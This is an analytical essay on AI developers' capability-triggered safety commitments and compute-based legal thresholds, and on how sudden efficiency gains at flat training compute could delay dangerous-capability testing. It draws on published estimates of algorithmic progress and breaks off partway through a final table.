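# Capability-triggered AI safety commitments and sudden gains in architectural efficiency

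## What capability-triggered commitments are and why a jump at flat compute tests them

A capability-triggered commitment is a promise by an AI developer to put stronger safeguards in place once one of its models can do certain dangerous things, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a number of other companies publish these promises under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. These documents, generally called frontier safety frameworks, set out which capabilities call for which safeguards and how the developer will test for those capabilities.

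Testing a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities is slow, so developers do it only when the computing power used for training rises, a release is approaching, or a scheduled date arrives. Tracking computing power made sense while models improved mainly because developers used more of it. But a better design can make a model much more capable with the same computing power. Testing may then happen late or not at all, and the developer may be obliged to add stronger safeguards without knowing it.

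### The if-then form

The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls these promises "if-then commitments" and gives their general form. If a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if it needs time to put them in place. Part of the appeal is political, since people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they will never arrive can agree to the same text. The most demanding requirements apply only if a model has the capability, and until then a sceptic has to accept little more than some testing. The arrangement does depend on someone noticing when a model gains the capability.

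A real threshold of this kind came into play in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives its wording. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, with no human stepping in, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. That is the "if". The "then" is stricter than at the level below, which OpenAI calls High. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A Critical one needs safeguards against the associated risks during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it, as METR's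 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

On August 6, after a few days of results from an upcoming model named Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security around the model, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model does meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company had therefore begun acting more than three weeks before it had a firm finding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

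### Where the commitments came from

The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on September 26 under the organisation's earlier name, ARC Evals. In METR's view, a good policy covers five things: the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, the protections a developer needs, the procedures for catching early warning signs, the response if capabilities outrun protections (including a pause if necessary), and a way for outsiders to check that the developer follows the policy. Anthropic (2023) had consulted METR and put the first such policy into effect a week earlier, on September 19. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024.

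Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that the signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, and that they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. They also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. The archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to assess a model before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds.

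The first policies were meant to address more than increases in computing power. METR explained in a footnote that "scaling" included better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. Anthropic defined it as a broad increase in capabilities, "either through increasing compute used in training or through algorithmic improvements". These commitments are therefore meant to cover a jump that comes from a new design. Whether such a jump also triggers the tests depends on details that differ between frameworks.

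The promises have also changed in how binding they are. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though each developer describes its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace for the industry.

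### From trigger to safeguards

Between a new model and a new safeguard there are four steps.

1. An evaluation trigger goes off: some event or measurement makes the developer look closely at a model.
2. The developer runs a full assessment, the thorough and slow testing of the model against the capability thresholds.
3. It compares the results with the threshold, or with a warning level somewhat below it. The margin between the two is the safety buffer.
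4. If the model has reached the warning level, the developer puts the matching safeguards in place, and holds back training or release if they are not ready.

Many developers run a quick, mostly automated check before the second step to see whether the full assessment is worth running.

Under its 2023 policy, since replaced, Anthropic would assess a model after each fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power) and also every three months. Testers could start with a simple test, such as a multiple-choice quiz, and move on to harder ones only if the model did well. They had to make sure that a model's training to refuse dangerous requests did not hide its abilities. Anthropic set the test thresholds slightly below the level that would cause concern. If a model reached them, the company would activate the next tier of protections before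 training further, or pause if that tier did not exist yet.

The full assessment is impractical to run all the time. In the ideal version for weapons advice, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, testers would give determined people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and see whether they succeeded more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. The nearest substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, are still expensive and can take months. Most tests in use are therefore much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe in that respect, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

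Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it also cannot show that the risk is high (Anthropic, 2026). It supported an extensive wet-lab trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

### Compute, architecture and the reference case

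To see what a sudden gain does to this chain, a few terms are necessary. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The architecture is the design of the network: the arrangement of its parts and the way information passes between them. Post-training is the training that comes after the main run, for example fine-tuning on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, in which a score for each attempt steers the model towards better ones. (Some developers use the word more loosely. Anthropic in 2023 included tools and clever prompting.)

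An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old architecture needs three units of compute to reach that level and a new architecture needs one, the gain is threefold. Most such gains come from many small improvements. An efficiency jump is a large gain that arrives within one model or one training run.

Gains from more compute and better methods multiply. In Anthropic's example of a year of ordinary progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each increase threefold, which makes a ninefold "effective scaleup". A developer who tracked only compute in this example would measure just a threefold increase.

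The reference case is an invented, extreme example of this, with round numbers. A developer trained its last fully assessed model with 5×10^26 FLOP. Its next model uses the same amount of compute, over a 90-day training run, but has a new architecture that performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the compute.

| | Last assessed model | New model | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
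| Training compute (FLOP) | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 1 |
| Efficiency relative to the old architecture | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 5×10^26 | 5×10^27 | 10 |

Suppose for simplicity that the tenfold gain holds throughout the run and that the developer uses compute at a constant rate. Then the new model matches the old one on day 9, after using a tenth of its compute. For the remaining 81 days, it is more capable than anything the developer has assessed. Any improvement from better post-training would add to that lead.

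### What a jump leaves intact and what it can break

The capability threshold itself still applies when capability jumps without more compute. OpenAI defines its Critical level in terms of exploits, targets and human involvement, and doesn't mention how much compute went into the model. A system that can break into hardened networks meets the description whether it gained that ability through ten times the hardware or a better architecture. This is an advantage over rules that use compute as a proxy for danger. Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold can still be difficult, since the ambiguity Anthropic ran into can affect any model near a threshold, however it got there.

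A tenfold rise in effective compute also does not mean that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the last model was far below the threshold, the new one may still be well below it, and a general improvement does not necessarily raise every dangerous skill equally. But the developer does not know whether the new model has crossed a threshold until it tests the model.

The decision to test can fail first. If the developer is waiting for training compute to grow by some multiple, it has no reason to test when compute stays flat, because the growth factor is 1. The policy still contains the capability threshold, but nobody checks the model against it.

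The safety buffer can fail too. A developer sizes the buffer to the growth it expects between assessments, and a jump can exceed the whole buffer. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was a factor of six in effective compute, which was generous given its fourfold testing interval. But if the old model in the reference case had been just under the warning level, and nobody had tested during the training run, the new model would have finished past the threshold.

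A sudden jump also shortens the time to prepare. The Carnegie Endowment argues for acting in advance partly because dangerous capabilities could emerge rapidly while key mitigations take a long time to develop. Developers cope by forecasting, so if they expect a capability in two years, they can hire and build towards that date. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a tenfold rise takes a little over twelve months. In the reference case it takes three months, and the developer loses most of a year it had planned to use.

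Anthropic was already preparing the tier of protections it called ASL-3 when it published its first policy in September 2023, and it activated them twenty months later, in May 2025. That gap overstates the building time, perhaps by a lot, because the company activated the protections when its models required them, and parts may have been ready earlier. Still, twenty months is much longer than 90 days. Some safeguards, such as blocking a user's access, take minutes, but security good enough to stop a determined thief from copying a model takes a long time to build.

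### The triggers in use

Every step after the first depends on what triggers the process. Frameworks and regulators use four kinds of trigger, often in combination.

- A raw-compute trigger goes off when training compute passes a fixed number of FLOP or a set multiple of an earlier model's, though the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, treats compute as at best an initial filter.
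- An effective-compute trigger counts efficiency gains along with the hardware, as in Anthropic's original rule of one assessment per fourfold rise.
- A release or measured-change trigger goes off when a developer is about to deploy a new model, or when its tests show that an existing one has become materially more capable.
- A calendar trigger goes off after a fixed period whatever has happened in between, such as the six months that Microsoft set as its maximum interval between light tests, according to METR.

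## How large and how sudden past efficiency gains have been

The reference case assumes a tenfold gain in efficiency between one model and the next. Estimates of the average gain for language models range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, which is too wide to settle whether a tenfold gain is extreme. The history of particular inventions gives a better idea of how large a single gain can be.

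### Two ways to measure a gain

The usual measure of an efficiency gain is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare a new method with an old one. If a model trained with the new method and compute C gets a certain score, and the old method would need an estimated compute C′ to get the same score, the gain is C′/C.

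Nobody trains a second giant model just to find C′, so researchers estimate it indirectly. One approach is to fit a curve to many models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had the publication date, the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training text D, and the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They started from a known formula, or scaling law:

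L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho's team then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that each parameter and each word of data counts for more every year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but warned that they had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

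Curve fitting covers many models cheaply, but it is a poor way to find sudden gains. A formula with steady exponential growth spreads any such gain over the surrounding years, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no reliable information about short periods or single inventions. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also treats all developers as equally good at any given date. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, reports a criticism that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

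A simpler variant picks a level of performance and tracks the least training compute needed to reach it over time. The results can be absurd when there are only a few models at each level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or roughly 240 million-fold, in a year.

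Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead removed or replaced one component of a small modern language model, retrained it, and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. This method gives much better evidence of what causes a gain, but it is expensive, so the largest models in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model.

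Separate gains do not simply multiply. Based on the individual results, all the changes together should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an older architecture, but the model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Tuning also complicates comparisons, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for current designs and much less time on the ones they replaced. And outsiders can only measure the effect of removing components they know about.

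### The average pace

The lowest recent estimate comes from Patel and Han (2026). For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they took one open training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year. They expect the recipes to matter more at large scale, where many of the changes prevent training from breaking down. Better data may matter less there, since a large model can learn from a collection of text too big and messy for a small one.

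At the high end is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI. It tracks the model that took the least training compute to reach each level of capability. This measures how fast developers catch up to a level that someone has already reached, which is easier than getting there first. One reason is that they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the training compute, but notes that distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond the best model it could already train. A very high rate of catch-up is therefore weak evidence about whether a leading developer's next model will be far more capable than its last one.

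Falling prices are also easy to mistake for efficiency gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition. Excluding those factors, the price falls about threefold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this remaining drop to distillation.

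Other estimates fall between these extremes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four of them, one from the cost of running open models and three from training, and gets a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including post-training and better data, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

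The table shows how long a fourfold gain would take at each pace. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a fourfold rise in effective compute called for a new assessment.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, retraining small models | 1.57 | 37 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating from small models | 2.1 | 22 months |
| Tadepalli, pooling four estimates | 2.5 | 18 months |
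| Ho and colleagues, fitting a curve to 231 models | 2.7 | 17 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10 | 7 months |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 60 | 4 months |

Compute has mattered more than efficiency gains at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Improvements shared across developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Over the whole data set, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and they attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. These figures make a large jump in performance without more compute look unusual. But the data end in March 2025, so they include little of the period in which developers put most of their effort into post-training.

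### Gains that grow with scale

The size of an efficiency gain can depend on how much compute the developer uses. Suppose that an old architecture's reducible loss, the part above the minimum any model can reach, falls with compute C as a·C^(−b), and that a new architecture's falls as a′·C^(−b′). The gain is the compute the old architecture would need to match the new one's loss, divided by the compute the new one uses, and it is proportional to C^(b′/b − 1). If b and b′ are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b′ is 30% larger than b, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

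Gundlach and colleagues looked for such a difference by training three kinds of model at a range of sizes. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, which processes text one word at a time while updating a running memory. The second was a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the others in parallel. The third was a transformer without several of the improvements researchers have made since 2017.

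The two transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements seem to help about equally at any scale. The LSTM improved more slowly. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the lowest level of performance compared, and 29 times as efficient at the highest. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77-fold at the compute of 2017. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, the figure used for 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data adds 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the move to transformers and the better balance, and both give larger gains at larger scale.

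Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes that the curves keep their shape over at least five more orders of magnitude of compute. I put little weight on the exact multiple.

 The direction of the effect is more secure, since earlier researchers found the same advantage for transformers in speech modelling.

Before those experiments, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had sorted inventions by whether they need scale. Compute-independent inventions help at any scale. For example, rotary positional embeddings, a better way to encode word order, improve efficiency about 1.7-fold. Compute-dependent inventions, such as the transformer, do little or even hurt until the developer uses a lot of compute, but they tend to bring larger gains.

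The paper's own tests, on two small models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, support this only in part. Sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the others, was half as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model and about equal to it in the larger, so it had not yet shown a benefit. The gains from changes classed as compute-independent also varied with model size. Three of them together improved efficiency 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger.

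If most past progress came from applying more compute to two old ideas, progress should slow when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. But a leading developer already has a great deal of compute, so capability could still jump without more. If the developer finds a new architecture whose advantage grows with scale, it gets the full advantage in its first full-size run, after small trial runs that showed much less.

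### From the transformer to hybrid attention

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It beat the best earlier English-to-German translation system with 3.3×10^18 FLOP of training compute, compared with 7.7×10^19 for the earlier system. A larger version equalled the best earlier English-to-French system with about a fiftieth of the compute. Sanderson and colleagues therefore estimate the gain at 20- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 7.2-fold from their curve, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

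Language models were using the transformer by 2018, but it is hard to find a clear break in the record of efficiency gains. When Ho's team tested for a change in the rate of progress, they found a pronounced one at the start of 2017 but little at other cut-off years, and they didn't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up. They also attribute 79% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer to the larger number of parameters.

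Compute-optimal training changes how developers divide compute between model size and training data, and leaves the architecture unchanged. In 2020 the standard advice was to put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate a gain of two- to fourfold, depending on the size of the model. DeepMind's demonstration is close to a small version of the reference case. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and Chinchilla scored about seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad exam. Other developers could adopt the new rule in their next training run because it needed no new hardware, but few have published enough for outsiders to tell when they did.

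Mixture-of-experts took much longer to be adopted. In this design, parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, or experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word. The idea dates from 1991, and *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) traces its first very large use to a 137-billion-parameter LSTM-based model in 2017. GPT-4 is rumoured to have used the design in 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 did in December 2024, so it took six or seven years to get from the first large trial to leading models.

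Estimates of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain from the literature, while Sanderson and colleagues use a sevenfold gain from a Google experiment with equal compute per word. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, and finds that the advantage grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) instead describes conditions under which more experts give the same proportional benefit at every scale. None of this work documents a sudden rise in capability when leading developers switched to mixture-of-experts models.

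DeepSeek-V3 combined mixture-of-experts with a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2.79 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips used for training). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours and did no better. Sanderson and colleagues get an elevenfold gain from this comparison, but they warn that the chips differed and that several improvements arrived together. Llama was also a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every word, which makes DeepSeek-V3's gain look larger. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek's models as a group were only 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, while Microsoft's were about 60 times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 brought a developer with much less compute close to the leaders, but it did not suddenly raise the best available capability.

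The latest architectural changes mostly concern attention. Ordinary attention relates every word to every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. It is worse at retrieving details, so developers mix the two. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, two leading open models, have three linear layers for each ordinary one, according to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026). DeepSeek compresses the stored information about earlier words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a length of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the compressed information takes up about 2% of the memory that a common design needs. In September the company took this approach further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which it presents as a way to make long-running agents cheaper.

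These savings are mainly in the computing resources needed to run a model on long texts. There is also some evidence of better training: in *Every Attention Matters* (2025), the fitted curves for hybrid models show consistently lower loss than ordinary attention at equal training compute. Sanderson and colleagues credit sparse attention with a 4.8- to 7-fold gain, but they derive this largely from speed measurements, and such methods took about six years after their publication in 2019 to reach leading open models. No sudden rise in capability has appeared so far. One could occur indirectly, since handling long texts with fewer computing resources also makes long chains of reasoning less demanding to run. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees signs that large developers have become more willing to adopt big architectural changes than they were between 2022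 and 2024.

### Post-training and reasoning models

Some of the largest gains need almost no additional training. Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply to a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools or having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Most techniques improved performance on the relevant benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

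Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, scored higher on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics than a model trained with twenty times as much compute. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Asking a model to think step by step requires no training and improved results on many benchmarks as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, though the longer answers took about ten times as much compute to generate. Such gains are often limited to certain tasks. Training models to follow instructions improved that skill as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but did not improve performance on many other language tasks. Davidson's team estimated these figures from published results rather than new experiments, so they have little confidence in any single one.

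Reasoning models had a broader effect. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to favour chains that lead to good answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

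That is nearly the reference case, but with a new kind of post-training instead of a new architecture. The source of the gain also differs. In Anthropic's Claude models, about half came from the training and half from letting the model think longer when it answers. The estimate depends on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built from.

The gains varied widely by skill. In Codeforces programming contests, o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*. But about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken.

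Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves for four measures of capability. On three of them, the best-fitting curve had a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, after which reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on Epoch's general index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward.

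The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models easily because a computer can check the answers. This is somewhat reassuring about dangerous skills that are hard to check, such as practical laboratory work, but not about hacking, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

Training compute was a poor guide to these gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and eighteen months of improvement came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A trigger based on a rise in total training compute would not have gone off.

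The method also spread fast. Within months, DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, came close to o1. The size of DeepSeek's gain is harder to establish, because DeepSeek had already trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3, on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

### How often large jumps happen

| Change | Estimated gain | Time until leading models used it | Sudden rise in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
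| Transformer | 7 to 77 | 1 to 2 years | No clean break, as models also grew |
| Compute-optimal training | 2 to 4 | Unclear, possibly months | Yes, from Gopher to Chinchilla |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2 to 7, perhaps more | 6 to 7 years | None documented |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 11 against one rival | None (it was a leading open model) | For DeepSeek, but not at the frontier |
| Sparse and hybrid attention | Uncertain for training | About 6 years for sparse attention | None documented |
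| Reasoning training | About 10 (1 to 100) | None (o1 was a leading model) | Yes, mainly in mathematics and programming |

The transformer and reasoning training each improved efficiency at least fourfold on nearly every central estimate. Mixture-of-experts exceeds fourfold on some estimates, and compute-optimal training reaches fourfold at most. There have therefore been between two and four gains of this size in the nine years since 2017, or one every two to five years. The sample is small and includes only inventions that became famous because they worked.

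A developer can also get a fourfold gain between two models without any single jump. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, small improvements would add up to fourfold in seven months, well within the time between some flagship models. At the pace Patel and Han measured, the same gain would take three years. A steady gain is easier to forecast and plan for than a sudden one.

People who expect smooth progress can point out that most inventions bring modest gains. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most individual changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the combined gain was smaller than the individual gains multiplied together. New architectures have often taken years to reach leading models, which gives developers time to learn what the architectures can do. Better data accounts for much of the improvement, and it tends to come from many small refinements. Developers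 also often use a gain to make a model cheaper, in which case there is no visible leap in capability.

But some of the apparent smoothness comes from formulas that assume steady progress. Gundlach's team broke the total down by invention and found long periods of small refinements separated by rare architectural transitions. They suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. Reasoning models visibly broke the trend within months of being announced. On this evidence, a tenfold gain between one model and the next is uncommon, but a developer that plans to train leading models for several years should expect a similar one.

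Secrecy makes it harder to judge how often sudden gains occur. The delay between publication and use can be measured only for published inventions, and a developer that keeps a discovery to itself can use it in its next model. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency that public information does not explain. After allowing for the developer and the release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile turned compute into exam scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Much of this gap probably reflects distillation, specialised training and small models, so it is not evidence of secret architectures 41 times better than the public ones. Still, a tenfold difference between two models from one developer is within the spread they measured.

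AI-assisted research could make past efficiency gains an even worse guide to future ones. Signs of AI's effect are already visible in ordinary engineering. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Improvements to training data may be especially easy to automate, because an AI system can test many data sets on small models and keep what works.

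In Tadepalli's model, this would lead to self-sustaining acceleration at fixed compute only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled AI's efficiency and AI also took over further research tasks quickly enough. The central estimate is a 2.1-fold efficiency gain per doubling, just above the threshold, and progress accelerates in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training runs. Epoch AI's Ho expects the need for that compute to slow progress considerably, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year.

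## Triggers set in raw training compute

The best-known raw-compute triggers are now in law rather than in developers' own frameworks. These laws impose certain duties when a model's training compute exceeds a fixed threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York.

The main advantage of training compute as a trigger is that a developer can calculate it before training ends, because it has to reserve its chips long before then. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists, and their full range may become clear only after release. Legislators did not choose compute for its accuracy as a measure of danger. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text of the EU's AI Act, calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

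The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to do the sum. One counts hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak the developer achieves. The other multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If it runs at half that rate, the 5×10^26 FLOP of the reference case require about 130,000 chips for 90 days, which is too many for a developer to use by accident.

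### The EU's line

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The amendments of July 2026 left this number unchanged. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

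The developer should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because later training counts too.

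The total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It excludes compute used to train a larger "parent" model for distillation. It also excludes compute used for research into more efficient training, on the grounds that such research improves the model only through what people learn from it. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute to find a new architecture without bringing the resulting model closer to the threshold.

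A different rule applies when another company modifies a finished model. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The kind of reasoning training behind o1 brought a roughly tenfold gain. A company that applied it to someone else's open model would probably use less than 20% of the original compute, which is below the indicator.

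### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law applies to a developer as soon as it begins training such a model. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

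New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original version applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version instead adopts California's definition of a covered model. New York also replaced compute with revenue in its definition of a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute itself, so changing it would probably require new legislation.

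### What a jump does to a fixed line

The table applies these thresholds to the reference case and to a second, much smaller invented developer that trains with 8×10^24 FLOP. That training would take about 2,100 H100 chips 90 days, under the same assumptions as before. Both developers switch to an architecture that is ten times as efficient.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Performs like an older model trained with | EU line (10^25) | California and New York line (10^26) |
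|---|---|---|---|---|
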